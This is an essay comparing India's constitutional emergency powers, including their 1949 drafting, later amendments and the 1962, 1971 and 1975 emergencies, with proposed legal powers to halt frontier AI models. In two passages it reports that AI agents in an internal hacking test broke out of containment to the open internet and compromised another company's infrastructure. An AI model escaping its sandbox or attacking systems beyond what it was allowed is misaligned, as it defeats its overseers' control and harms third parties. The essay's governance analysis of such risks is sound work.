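# Emergency suspension of rights as a model for temporary powers over frontier AI

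## What emergency powers are and why AI regulation borrows from them

An emergency power is a legal authority that lets a government temporarily do in a crisis what the law normally forbids. Most democratic constitutions contain one. According to International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a guide for constitution drafters, such provisions may let a government limit or suspend some rights, concentrate decisions in the central executive and delay elections. A committee of the International Law Association, a society of international lawyers, reports that of 180 constitutions in a database, 166 had an emergency provision in 2021 and 123 authorised the suspension of constitutional rights. India's constitution allows suspension, and India's record of using it is among the best documented. The constitutions of Canada, Japan and the United States either have no emergency clause or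 do not allow constitutional rights to be suspended.

In 2026 legislators began drafting powers of this kind for artificial intelligence. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a dangerous model through orders that lapse after a few months. TechRound reported that in Britain the MP Alex Sobel and 11 supporters sought emergency powers for ministers to shut down data centres and AI systems. Existing AI law gives legislators little to build on. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none gave a complete account of when it could start again. When the US government halted two models from the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, it used export-control law. In *A Kill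 Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal authority plausible but wanted Congress to supply "meaningful standards and a defined process". The main reason to look to emergency law is that it has long worked on standards and process for temporary powers.

### Suspending a right and restricting it

If a newspaper prints troop movements, an official might use an ordinary security law to close it for a month. The constitution protects the press but permits reasonable restrictions, so the publisher can argue in court that a month is too long, or that banning one kind of article would have been enough. The government has to answer that argument, and if it cannot, the paper reopens. Press freedom binds the government throughout, and the dispute is about how much restriction that freedom allows.

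Now suppose the government first issues a proclamation of emergency that suspends press freedom, and the same official then closes the same paper for the same month. The publisher has lost the best argument, because even a judge who finds the closure wildly excessive cannot strike it down for infringing a suspended right. The publisher may still be able to argue that the official had no authority under the statute, that the closure had nothing to do with the emergency, or, in some countries, that the proclamation itself was invalid. These complaints are narrower, and a careful official can usually avoid giving grounds for them.

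Suspending a right can mean either that it stops binding the government or that it still exists but nobody can go to court to enforce it. India's constitution has an article for each. The difference matters most afterwards, when someone asks whether the government's actions were unlawful all along.

Human rights treaties contain a similar device called derogation, in which a state declares a temporary departure from some of its duties. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes derogation from the ordinary limits that always apply to rights such as free expression. The main treaties require the state to notify the other parties and set a high threshold, typically a public emergency "threatening the life of the nation". Severe measures do not always require derogation, and the International Law Association's committee advises governments to ask first whether the ordinary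 limits are enough. Belgium did so during the COVID-19 pandemic and concluded that it could justify its restrictions on assembly, movement and education without derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights. Lithuania considered derogating and decided it did not need to. The committee cites a count in which 107 states declared an emergency at home during the pandemic but only 31 notified a treaty body.

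The distinction is also less clear in practice. International judges tend to consider whether a measure was proportionate even if the state has derogated, and the committee itself calls the difference blurred.

This distinction matters for AI because the United States, home of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has no general clause for suspending constitutional rights. An American halt order, however urgent, would be an ordinary restriction and would have to survive a challenge from a developer whose rights remained in force. The American bills borrow procedures and time limits from emergency law but do not suspend rights. They are therefore milder than the Indian clauses, and evidence about suspending rights only partly applies to them.

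### The parts of an emergency power

Every emergency power needs a trigger, meaning the facts that must exist, or that someone must find to exist, before anyone can use the power. Constitutions set very different triggers. In Chad, a threat to the "Institutions of the Republic" is enough, while Egypt's constitution does not define an emergency and leaves the matter to statute. It matters whether the trigger is a fact or an official's opinion of the facts, because a court can check a fact but will usually defer to an opinion.

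In most countries the president or prime minister declares the emergency, and the legislature must often review the declaration within a set time. Germany requires a two-thirds parliamentary majority for a state of defence. Choosing who decides is partly a trade-off between speed and caution, and a power meant for attacks that unfold in hours is of little use if it requires a long debate first.

Scope covers which rights the government may set aside, what it may do, to whom, and where. Ukraine's 2015 derogation applied to Crimea and the eastern regions. After Russia's 2022 invasion, the government extended it to the whole country.

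Many constitutions, including those of France, Brazil and Ecuador, also set a date on which an emergency expires unless it is renewed. How much this protects people depends on what renewal requires. If a signature is enough, a three-month order can last ten years. A stricter rule requires a fresh finding, which is a new official determination that the danger exists based on current facts.

Courts tend to limit what a government does in an emergency rather than reject its claim that one exists. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that the country faced an emergency but held that detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial was disproportionate. In Colombia, nobody has to bring a case for review to begin, because the government must send its emergency decrees to the Constitutional Court the day after it issues them.

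Last, the power has to end. It may lapse, a legislature may revoke it, or a court may set it aside. A rescission condition also requires the authority to withdraw its order once a stated condition is met. Since that may happen before the order expires, an order can sensibly have both a rescission condition and an expiry date, as orders under the FRONTIER Act would.

Perez divides the power to stop a machine into four parts. Two match this list: who may order the stop and what evidence justifies it. The other two, which come up less often when the target is a newspaper, are whether and where in the system a stop is technically possible, and whose knowledge counts. The last is awkward when the company facing the order understands the model better than anyone in government.

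### What there is to halt

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators use computing power or money as a stand-in. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rival AI Kill Switch Act would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*.

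Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of data through specialised chips in data centres, gradually adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model's outputs become useful. As Rozenshtein explains, anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. When a company offers its model over the internet, usually through a connection called an API, users send requests and get answers back, but the weights stay on servers that the company controls.

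A halt order can aim at four things, and they are not equally easy to stop.

Public access is the easiest to suspend, because the developer only has to stop answering requests. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) concludes from the June halt that an administrative order can withdraw such a model at any time and without notice. Orders can also be narrower, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts or uses, end user access, and shut a model down completely. Even a narrow order can have wide effects. The June directive applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

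Training is harder to stop, mostly because someone has to know it is happening. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), an international limit would require states to ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips so that none went elsewhere.

Internal use, when a developer runs a model for its own work or testing, can also do harm, though the public may never hear of it. Perez recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that act on their own through software tools) were running in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, and some 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. A power that covered only public release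 would not have applied to this test.

A halt order is least effective once a model's weights have been published, because an order to the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded. The government can still forbid further publication or go after the people who run copies, but doing the latter for dangerous models would mean monitoring even small clusters of chips. *The Closing Window* judges that this could be prohibitively difficult, and that it would cost far less never to train such models. Halt orders therefore work best on models that developers still control, which may not be the most worrying ones.

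### Whose rights a halt order touches

A halt order most clearly affects business and property, because the developer cannot sell its service and the weights it spent heavily on go unused. In India, Article 19 protects both the freedom to carry on a trade and the freedom of speech, so a comparable order there would affect two of the freedoms that an emergency proclamation can suspend.

Whether a halt order also restricts speech is less settled. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the free speech clause of the US First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write in readable code and discuss with one another, but probably not the weights, which instruct a machine and convey no ideas between people. Their main precedent is a 1990s dispute over publishing encryption software, which they concede does not bind future courts.

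Users may have the better free-speech claim. Mark and Scher argue that text a person produces with a model is that person's speech, amplified by a tool. American courts also protect listeners. The right to receive information has covered even foreign propaganda whose authors had no claim of their own. On this view, blocking access to a model is a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it happens. Mark and Scher still expect courts to uphold a licensing scheme for model releases if it has proper procedural safeguards. They worry more that rulemaking would be too slow for AI. But they are discussing approval before release. Halting a model already on the market looks like a harder case, since the company and its customers would lose something they already have.

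Rights also require governments to protect people's lives against foreseeable threats, including those from private actors. The International Law Association's committee accepts that this duty may call for emergency measures.

### Three questions for the evidence

A limit on emergency powers holds when a government that wanted to go further could not, or had to undo what it had done. However well a limit is drafted, it is untested until a government tries to exceed it. India's governments used the country's original emergency clauses, but no national emergency appears to have tested the safeguards that parliament added in 1978.

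*Did the power end when the danger did?* An emergency can outlast its cause, and its measures can outlast the emergency by passing into ordinary law. Germany changed its code of criminal procedure in response to left-wing terrorism in the 1970s without formally declaring an emergency, so the change had no proclamation to expire with. An order can also end too early. Critics of emergency powers discuss this mistake less, but it would matter a good deal with a dangerous model. Someone also has to be able to tell that the danger has passed, which is easier with a flood than with a flaw in a model.

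It is unclear whether the result carries over to AI, because emergency powers usually apply to a whole population, while a halt order would apply to a handful of rich companies. Abuse could be less likely, since those companies can afford to go to court within days. But the power could also be weaker, since the regulator may depend on the companies for information.

No single kind of evidence answers all three questions. Constitutional texts set out a government's powers but reveal little about how it uses them. *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* (Horváth, 2025) compared forty constitutions and found that 38 mention emergencies and 25 provide for restricting rights during one. It largely leaves out ordinary statutes, although France's best-known emergency regime rests on one. National histories, India's above all, show how officials and courts behaved under pressure, but each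 covers only one country. Cross-national statistics can show whether a pattern is general, but it is hard to separate the effect of a clause from the character of the countries that adopt it. India's internet suspensions are a closer parallel to AI because they are repeated official orders to switch off a digital service. Emergency orders in aviation, finance and energy show expert regulators halting and restarting a company's operations under ordinary law, without suspending rights. The halts of AI models are directly relevant, but they are few and recent. The bills of 2026 show what their drafters have learned or failed to learn from these precedents, but not yet whether the drafting works.

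## How India's constitution suspends and restores the Article 19 freedoms

India's emergency power rests mainly on three articles. Article 352 governs the proclamation of emergency. Article 358 then frees public authorities from Article 19, and Article 359 lets the President suspend other rights by order. The Constituent Assembly, which wrote the constitution, adopted all three in August 1949 over strong objections. Parliament rewrote them between 1975 and 1978.

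### The six freedoms and their ordinary limits

Article 19, in the Constitution of India's *Fundamental Rights*, gives every citizen six freedoms:

- speech and expression
- peaceful assembly without arms
- forming associations or unions
- moving freely throughout India
- living in any part of India
- practising any profession, occupation, trade or business

Parliament removed a seventh freedom, concerning property, in 1979. It has also extended the freedom of association to cover co-operative societies, according to the Constitution of India's *Protection of certain rights regarding freedom of speech, etc*.

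A legislature may impose "reasonable restrictions" on any of these freedoms at any time, but only for listed purposes, which differ between freedoms. The list for speech is the longest: the sovereignty and integrity of India, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries, public order, decency or morality, contempt of court, defamation and incitement to an offence. For trade, the purpose is "the interests of the general public". Closing a business is therefore easier to justify than silencing a publication. This matters for AI models because they arguably have some features of both a business and a publication.

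### How an emergency begins, continues and ends

Article 352, in the Constitution of India's *Emergency Provisions*, lets the President proclaim an emergency if satisfied that war, external aggression or armed rebellion gravely threatens the security of India or part of it. These events need not have begun if the President is satisfied that they are imminent. The President also needs a written decision of the Cabinet, so in practice an emergency depends on ministers' judgment that the threat exists.

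Both houses of parliament must approve the proclamation within a month or it lapses. Approval in each house requires a majority of its total membership and two-thirds of the members present and voting. *The Constitution (Forty-fourth Amendment)* (Bhushan, 1978) says a proclamation should need the same majority as a constitutional amendment because it "virtually has the effect of amending the Constitution" by turning a federation into a unitary state and allowing the government to suspend rights.

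Approval lasts six months, and parliament can renew it by the same majority for six months at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. Article 356, which lets the central government take over the government of a state, has a three-year cap. But in 1990 and 1991 parliament passed three constitutional amendments that extended the limit to five years for Punjab, so a cap on emergencies might not have made much difference either.

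Ending an emergency is easier than renewing one. One-tenth of the lower house can demand a special sitting within 14 days. If a simple majority of those voting then rejects the emergency, the President must revoke the proclamation. In a house of 540 members, with everyone voting, the government would need 360 votes, or two-thirds, to approve or renew an emergency. Opponents of the emergency would need 54 signatures to force a sitting and 271 votes to end it. The upper house can refuse approval or renewal but can't end an emergency early.

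Parliament can renew an emergency under Article 352 by voting again, without making a new finding that the grounds for it still exist. The article also has no rescission condition, so nobody has to revoke the proclamation when a war ends. A party with two-thirds of both houses could renew an emergency for as long as it kept those seats. If a halt order on an AI model worked this way, it could continue for years without anyone testing the model again.

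### What happens to Article 19, and afterwards

Article 358 takes effect without a further order. While a proclamation of emergency based on war or external aggression is in force, Article 19 does not limit public authorities, from parliament down to local councils, as long as they act under a qualifying law.

Suppose parliament passes an emergency law that bans the sale of two-way radios, and the police close a radio shop. Article 19 would normally protect the shopkeeper's trade, but it doesn't during the emergency. When the emergency proclamation ends, the law automatically lapses "to the extent of the incompetency", so only the parts that Article 19 would have allowed as reasonable restrictions stay in force. The shop can reopen, but Article 358 exempts "things done or omitted to be done" before the law lapsed, so the shopkeeper cannot use Article 19 to challenge the earlier closure or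 recover the lost income.

According to the Constitution of India's *Suspension of provisions of article 19 during emergencies*, the 1948 draft had neither the automatic lapse nor the exception for past acts. Thakur Das Bhargava, a member of the Constituent Assembly of India, asked for an explicit time limit, but B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, replied that none was needed. He told the Assembly that "not only the law goes, but the act done also goes", so on his reading an arrest made under an emergency law would lose its legal basis too. The Assembly rejected Bhargava's amendment, but the final text included the automatic lapse he had wanted. It also protected past acts, contrary to what Ambedkar had said. An AI statute would have to settle whether an order halting a company's model remains valid after the emergency power lapses, if the evidence behind the order later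 proved wrong.

The 44th Amendment narrowed Article 358. Armed rebellion no longer triggers it, and it now covers only laws that expressly state their connection to the current emergency, along with official acts under those laws. An official can't apply an old licensing statute more harshly just because there is an emergency. Requiring a new law makes the power slower to use but leaves a clear record of which laws should lapse when the emergency ends. This requirement is probably the most useful piece of drafting in the Indian clauses for anyone writing an AI bill, and it would be very easy to copy.

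Article 359 does require an order, in which the President names particular fundamental rights. Nobody can then go to court to enforce those rights for the length of the emergency, or a shorter period. Under the 1950 text, such an order only blocked enforcement, and the rights themselves formally remained. In 1975 parliament added a clause under which the named rights also stop binding public authorities. *Statement of Objects and Reasons* (Gokhale, 1975) argued that this had always been the intention. India's text therefore no longer separates suspending a right from suspending its remedy.

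Since 1979, orders under Article 359 have not been able to suspend enforcement of Article 20, which forbids retroactive crimes, double punishment and forced self-incrimination, or Article 21, which protects life and personal liberty. The government must put each order before parliament "as soon as may be", but the article sets no deadline and requires no vote. Article 358 does not automatically suspend Article 19 during an armed rebellion, but the President seems able to get around that limit by naming Article 19 in an order, since nothing in Article 359 prevents it.

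### Three versions of the text

The table compares the 1950 wording with the changes made during the emergency of 1975–77 and those made after it.

| | 1950 text | Changes of 1975–76 (38th and 42nd Amendments) | 44th Amendment of 1978 (in force June 1979) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | War, external aggression or internal disturbance | Same grounds, but proclamations may overlap | War, external aggression or armed rebellion |
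| Area | No provision for a proclamation covering only part of India | All or part of India, with some powers reaching neighbouring areas | No change |
| Cabinet's role | Not mentioned | No change | Written decision required |
| Courts | Not mentioned | No court may hear a challenge to a proclamation | Ban removed |
| First approval | Both houses within two months, no special majority | No change | Both houses within one month, special majority |
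| Duration once approved | Until revoked | No change | Six months, renewable without limit |
| Early end | President may revoke | No change | President must revoke if the lower house votes for it |
| Article 19 | Suspended by any proclamation | No change, apart from area | Suspended only for war or external aggression, and only for laws that cite the emergency |
| Other fundamental rights | An order can bar enforcement of any of them | The order also frees public authorities from those rights | Articles 20 and 21 exempt; only laws that cite the emergency benefit |

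The Constitution of India's *Proclamation of Emergency* shows that the original text gave parliament two months to approve a proclamation but set no expiry date after that, so a single vote could keep an emergency in force indefinitely.

The 38th Amendment then stopped courts from reviewing emergency proclamations by making the President's satisfaction that an emergency existed "final and conclusive". The change applied retrospectively, and challenges to a proclamation were still pending when it was made. Gokhale complained in his statement that such cases wasted public time and money. In the Rajya Sabha's *Constitution (Thirty-ninth Amendment) Bill, 1975* (1975), the record of the upper house's debate, a speaker defended the amendment as a mere clarification, because the President's judgment had always been "purely subjective". The 42nd Amendment allowed an emergency in only part of the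 country, which can limit the harm, but it also let some measures spread beyond that part.

Bhushan's bill of 1978 was meant to make such changes harder to repeat. It would have required a referendum, with a turnout of at least 51 per cent of the electorate, for any amendment taking away fundamental rights. The Act parliament passed does not include this requirement. A parliament with enough votes to approve an emergency therefore also has enough to rewrite the safeguards, unless the courts stop it. In 1988 parliament did add a special emergency article for Punjab, though with a two-year limit, and repealed it in January 1990, shortly before it was due to expire.

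### The dispute in the Constituent Assembly

Members of the Assembly saw many of these weaknesses in 1949. H. V. Kamath, the loudest critic, compared the draft to Article 48 of Germany's 1919 Weimar Constitution, which let the president suspend seven listed rights to restore public order. *In Weimar's Shadow* (2025) recounts that Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used it often, and that cabinets under his successor, Paul von Hindenburg, used it to bypass a divided parliament. In 1933 Hitler persuaded Hindenburg to suspend civil liberties under Article 48.

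Kamath thought the Indian draft was worse than Article 48, which required the president to inform parliament immediately and to withdraw the measures if parliament demanded it. The Indian draft had no such rule for suspending rights, and potentially allowed every fundamental right to be suspended. According to *The Deutsche Samvaad* (2024), the historian Granville Austin also found that Article 48 had influenced India's clauses, so the framers may have borrowed from the constitution they cited as a warning.

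In the *Constituent Assembly Debates* (1949), Shibban Lal Saksena replied that the comparison was unfair to the article on proclamations, which mainly shifted power from the states to the centre. *In Weimar's Shadow* lists him among those who dismissed Kamath's fears. But two days later, when the Assembly debated suspending court enforcement of rights, Saksena opposed it. He had been a prisoner in 1942, during the struggle for independence, and recalled that even the British had let detainees ask a High Court to review their imprisonment.

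However, Weimar had the parliamentary safeguard Kamath wanted, and it failed. He partly explained why when he blamed the combination of emergency powers and the power to dissolve parliament, since a dissolved parliament cannot demand anything. India's constitution only partly solves this problem, because an emergency can continue while there is no lower house to vote it down. If the lower house is dissolved before it has voted on a proclamation, the upper house alone can keep it in force until 30 days after the new lower house first sits.

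The defenders' main answer was that "the President" really meant a Cabinet that parliament could dismiss. Alladi Krishnaswami Ayyar, one of the drafters, added that a war "cannot be fought on principles of the Magna Carta" and doubted that the new state could count on every citizen's loyalty. T. T. Krishnamachari's argument seems better to me. He said that a government in serious trouble will find the power somewhere, as American presidents had when they stretched their role as commander-in-chief to fight the Civil War, so he preferred to write the power down with limits. One can say much the same about AI, since the US government had no halt statute in June 2026 and used export controls instead.

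Members also disagreed about how broad the grounds for an emergency should be. Ambedkar had replaced "domestic violence" with "internal disturbance" and added "external aggression" to cover attacks short of war. K. T. Shah told the Constituent Assembly of India that "internal disturbance" was very hard to define and that the slightest unrest might qualify. Brajeshwar Prasad wanted to add economic crises and subversive movements, or drop the list altogether, because nobody could predict how the next threat would arise. Mahavir Tyagi read the listed grounds as examples and asked Ambedkar to confirm this, while Jagat Narain Lal thought they were exhaustive.

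The critics lost nearly every vote, but much of what they asked for became law in 1978. This included a requirement for Cabinet advice, which Kamath had proposed, and a way for the lower house to reject a proclamation, which Shah had said was missing. The 1978 changes also removed "internal disturbance" as a ground for declaring an emergency. Orders under Article 359 still don't need parliament's approval, although Bhargava and Kamath had moved amendments to require it.

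### Would these clauses work for an AI incident?

Most AI emergencies would not meet the constitution's grounds for declaring an emergency, at least on the text alone. The easiest case is a foreign state using AI to attack India's power grid. "External aggression" could plausibly cover that, since Ambedkar chose the phrase for hostile acts that fall short of war. An accident, or a crime committed with a model's help, is much harder to fit. When OpenAI's test agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no foreign government had ordered the attack and nobody was in armed rebellion.

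Under the 1950 text, such an event might have counted as an "internal disturbance". The 1978 amendment ruled that out, and Bhushan stated explicitly that a disturbance short of armed rebellion is not enough. Natural disasters are not grounds for an emergency either. *Emergency Laws and Regulations in India* (2016) notes that India's disaster management law contains no power to declare one. If an AI system caused a financial crash, the President could proclaim a financial emergency under Article 360, but that would not suspend Article 19.

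A determined Cabinet might still call an attack of unknown origin "external aggression", and the two-thirds votes would then be the main political check. Adding "AI incident" to the list would cover such attacks, but Shah's objection would apply again, because the phrase could mean anything from a rogue cyberweapon to a chatbot outage. A halt law would work better with its own trigger, based on specific findings about a model.

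The next difficulty is whose rights the suspension would remove. Article 19 protects "all citizens", whereas Article 14, on equality before the law, protects any "person". On a plain reading, Anthropic and OpenAI have no Article 19 rights in India to suspend. The text is less clear on whether an Indian company can claim these rights, but its owners and staff can if they are citizens. Indian citizens who write with a foreign model, or who run firms that build products on it, can also claim them. If India ordered a foreign developer to halt, the strongest Article 19 claims would come from the developer's Indian customers.

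A foreign developer would have other protections. Article 300A prohibits depriving anyone of property except by authority of law. This right is outside the chapter on fundamental rights, so neither Article 358 nor Article 359 suspends it. But the protection is weak, since a valid statute satisfies it. Equality before the law might help more if a government singled out one company, but an Article 359 order could suspend that right.

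I doubt India would need to declare an emergency to take temporary powers over frontier AI. A law that let regulators halt a dangerous model could be justified as a restriction on trade in the interests of the general public. The constitution even allows parliament to reserve an industry for the state and exclude citizens from it completely. Under Article 31A, a law that lets the state take over the management of property "for a limited period" in the public interest is also safe from challenge under Articles 14 and 19. Such a law could give the state temporary control of a company's assets without a proclamation of emergency.

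Restrictions on speech are harder to justify, because public safety is not one of the listed purposes. If a model gave people detailed help with making a pathogen, the government would probably rely on public order or the security of the state. It would have a weaker case against a model that gave bad medical advice. In either case, users could argue that blocking one capability would have been enough.

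Some members made a similar point against Article 358 in 1949, arguing that Article 19 already allowed restrictions for security and public order and so did not need to be suspended. That objection looks strong for a halt order aimed at a few models, because a regulator with good evidence of danger should usually be able to defend its order as a reasonable restriction. Suspending Article 19 would mainly help a regulator whose evidence was poor or whose order went too far.

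## What happened in India's three national emergencies

India has proclaimed three national emergencies, all on the grounds set out in its original 1950 constitution. Two began when a neighbouring country attacked, and each continued for more than five years after the fighting stopped. The third began in peacetime, thirteen days after a court ruled against the prime minister.

| | 1962 | 1971 | 1975 |
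|---|---|---|---|
| Stated ground | External aggression (China) | External aggression (Pakistan) | Internal disturbance |
| Main fighting | 20 October to 21 November 1962 | 3 to 17 December 1971 | None |
| Proclaimed | 26 October 1962 | 3 December 1971 | 25 June 1975 |
| Revoked | 10 January 1968 | 27 March 1977 | 21 March 1977 |
| Days in force | 1,902 | 1,941 | 635 |
| Days in force after the fighting | 1,876, including a second war in 1965 | 1,927 | Not applicable |

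The 1971 emergency was in force throughout the 1975 emergency. India was under a proclamation of emergency for about ten and a half of the fourteen and a half years between October 1962 and March 1977.

### 1962: war with China

China first attacked India's northern border on 8 September 1962, according to the Supreme Court of India in *Biren Dutta* (1964). China's main offensive began on 20 October, and six days later President Sarvepalli Radhakrishnan proclaimed an emergency. According to the International Labour Organisation's *Special Report* (1962), he also issued the Defence of India Ordinance, which gave the government wartime powers, including detention without trial. On 3 November he barred anyone detained under the ordinance from going to court to enforce Article 21, which protects life and liberty, or Article 22, which entitles detainees to be told why they are being held and to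 have a board review their detention.

According to Live History India's *Emergency In India*, the ceasefire came within a month of the proclamation, but Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru did not revoke the emergency. In February 1964 Tridib Kumar Chaudhuri moved a resolution asking the Lok Sabha, the lower house, to recommend revocation (*Resolution re: Proclamation of Emergency*, 1964). The emergency was still in force when India and Pakistan went to war in 1965, so the government already had emergency powers and did not have to ask parliament for them. The two countries settled that war at Tashkent in January 1966, but the emergency continued for another two years.

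By 1967 the government no longer wanted the emergency in most of the country. Home Minister Y. B. Chavan said in the Lok Sabha's *Statement re. Continuance of Emergency* (1967) that the government had already stopped using the powers outside certain areas. It hoped to end the emergency outside those areas on 1 July, but first wanted clear constitutional authority for an emergency covering only part of India. Parliament did not add that authority until 1976. The proclamation therefore stayed in force nationwide until January 1968, when the President revoked it entirely, as the Lok Sabha's *Papers Laid* (1968) records.

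An official who must either keep an entire order or revoke it has a reason to keep it as long as any part seems useful. A halt order on an AI model could stay in force for the same reason if one use remained dangerous and the regulator had no power to allow the others.

The main legal challenge came from detainees in Punjab and Bombay, who brought 26 appeals. They argued that the detention law violated their fundamental rights, and the Attorney-General could not deny it. The Supreme Court of India nevertheless ruled against them in *Makhan Singh Vs. State of Punjab* (1964). It held that the President's order barred any case, whatever its legal form, that required a court to decide whether officials had breached one of the suspended rights. Even an invalid law could therefore keep people in prison until the order ended. Justice Subba Rao dissented in part. He thought the High Courts could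 still release detainees using their separate power under the ordinary code of criminal procedure.

The majority left some arguments open. A detainee could still claim that officials had ignored the detention law's mandatory rules or acted in bad faith, that parliament had delegated too much of its power, or that the detention breached a right the order did not name. Narrower complaints like these usually survive a suspension of rights, and in 1963 they still gave detainees some protection.

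M. C. Setalvad, who argued for the detainees, warned the judges that the emergency might last a long time. They replied that its length "must inevitably be left to the executive" and that the real safeguard against abuse was vigilant public opinion. The emergency continued for more than four years after the judgment.

### 1971: war with Pakistan

Pakistan attacked on 3 December 1971, and President V. V. Giri proclaimed an emergency the same day. Both houses of parliament approved it a day later, the lower house unanimously, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Babu Rao Allias P.B. Samant Vs. Union of India and Ors* (1987). The constitution's original text required no further approval, so votes taken on the second day of a two-week war were enough to sustain an emergency that lasted until 1977. The dates of revocation contradict the Deccan Herald's claim that governments lifted the emergencies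 of 1962 and 1971 once the wars had passed.

The government also used the war emergency for new purposes. In November 1974, almost three years after the fighting, the President barred people held under one provision of the Maintenance of Internal Security Act (MISA) from enforcing several rights in court. The order was to last six months or until the emergency ended, whichever came first. In June 1975 the President extended the six-month limit to twelve months, which required only a signature.

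The courts did enforce one limit during this period. The government rationed newsprint, and its policy for 1972–73 restricted newspapers to ten pages. Companies that owned several papers could not start a new one, even by using paper from their existing quota. When publishers sued, the government replied that Article 358 had suspended their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Bennett Coleman & Co. & Ors. Vs. Union of India* (1972) because the government was continuing its policy from before the emergency, and Article 358 did not protect old restrictions that had been unlawful from the start.

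The judges cited a 1967 case about an order that Madhya Pradesh had made against Thakur Bharat Singh under a 1959 security law. In that case the Supreme Court of India had held that officials needed a valid law authorizing their actions, even in an emergency, and that it was not enough that the legislature could have passed one.

Having found that Article 358 did not bar the challenge, the majority struck down most of the newsprint rules. It accepted that the government could ration scarce newsprint, but found that these rules controlled the newspapers themselves. Justice Mathew dissented, arguing that a newspaper that shrinks because newsprint is scarce has not lost its freedom of speech. The ruling also bears on whether companies can rely on Article 19, since it allows shareholders and editors who are citizens to bring the claim even if the company is also a party.

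This ruling is the closest of the Indian rulings to AI regulation because it concerns an input that a publisher cannot do without. If an Indian government rationed computing power, courts might apply the same distinction. They could accept a fair allocation but still object to rules about what each developer may build with its share.

### 1975: internal disturbance

On 12 June 1975 the Allahabad High Court found that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had misused government machinery in her 1971 election campaign, and disqualified her from elected office for six years. The Supreme Court let her remain prime minister for the time being but barred her from voting in parliament. Protests against her government were already growing. The Press Information Bureau's *The Emergency in India* (2025), an official factsheet, reports that the government accused the protest leader Jayaprakash Narayan of inciting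 police and soldiers to disobey orders. On 25 June President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed proclaimed an emergency on the ground of "internal disturbance".

*Safeguarding liberty* (Oka, 2025) states that Ahmed acted at Gandhi's request, without a prior recommendation from the Cabinet. The Cabinet met shortly before the announcement the next morning, according to a BBC correspondent's report carried in *Dawn*. By then the police had arrested opposition leaders in a dawn raid. The columnist Inder Jit used evidence from the Shah Commission to question whether Gandhi had lacked the time to call her ministers together first.

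The next government set up that commission in May 1977, under the former chief justice J. C. Shah, to investigate abuses during the emergency. According to South First's *Fifty years of emergency*, it found that Gandhi alone had decided to declare the emergency and that nothing justified doing so. *Judgment on Emergency*, an editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, quotes the commission's central finding, that she acted in a "desperate endeavour to save herself" from the court's verdict. Her political opponents appointed the commission, so its view of her motives should be treated with some caution. Its figures on detention are easier to check, because ministers gave parliament similar ones.

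The 1975 proclamation added little legal power. The Press Information Bureau dates the suspension of Article 19 to June 1975, but Article 358 had kept it suspended since December 1971. The President could also have used the war emergency to issue further orders under Article 359, as he had in 1974. If the government had revoked the 1971 proclamation on time, it would have needed a new one to suspend any rights in 1975.

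### What the government did with the powers

*India Has a Lesson for Trump* (Chaudhuri, 2019) reports that the police made more than 900 arrests in the first 24 hours and that the government banned 26 political organisations. In the Lok Sabha's *Oral Answers* (1977), a minister conceded that the police had arrested some leaders before the formal instructions went out on 26 June, and that the government had no record of orders given orally or by telephone.

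The best figure for detentions under the Maintenance of Internal Security Act (MISA) is 34,630, which the Home Minister gave in the Lok Sabha's *Written Answers* (1977). The Shah Commission's figure is close to 35,000. Republic World gives the commission's overall estimate as nearly 111,000 arrests, and the difference presumably consists of arrests under the separate Defence and Internal Security of India Rules. States used MISA very unevenly, with 5,475 detentions in Maharashtra and 34 in Himachal Pradesh, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1978).

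Censorship began on 26 June 1975. Editors needed clearance before printing news, opinion or photographs, and in the first days the authorities cut electricity to newspaper offices in Delhi. Censors also controlled what newspapers could print about parliament and the courts, including the text of judgments. Officials sorted newspapers into "friendly", "neutral" and "hostile". In February 1976 the government merged the country's four main news agencies into one, and it abolished the Press Council.

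The sterilisation campaign, which people remember most bitterly, had no connection with any disturbance. The Press Information Bureau reports more than 10.7 million sterilisations over two years, during which several states denied rations, housing, jobs or medical care to people with more than two or three children who refused the operation. The Shah Commission recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the procedures. Chaudhuri says the campaign led by Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's son, in northern India had an opaque legal basis, and argues that the prime minister's circle began to keep secrets even from her. If so, the emergency had weakened control within the government as well as outside checks on it.

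Meanwhile, Parliament removed the legal threats to Gandhi. The 38th Amendment barred courts from reviewing the proclamation, and the 39th barred them from reviewing the prime minister's election. The 39th also added MISA to a constitutional list meant to shield statutes from challenges based on fundamental rights.

Parliament then postponed the election. The lower house's five-year term was due to end in early 1976, but the constitution lets parliament extend it by up to a year at a time during an emergency, and parliament did so twice. In 1977 a taxpayer, P. B. Samant, filed a case arguing that he owed nothing under the Finance Act of 1976 because the house that passed it had outlived its term. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in December 1987, holding that both emergencies had been validly in force. A ruling that takes ten years can't restrain a 21-month emergency, and it would help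 an AI developer even less, because the model might be obsolete long before the court ruled.

### ADM Jabalpur and the end of habeas corpus

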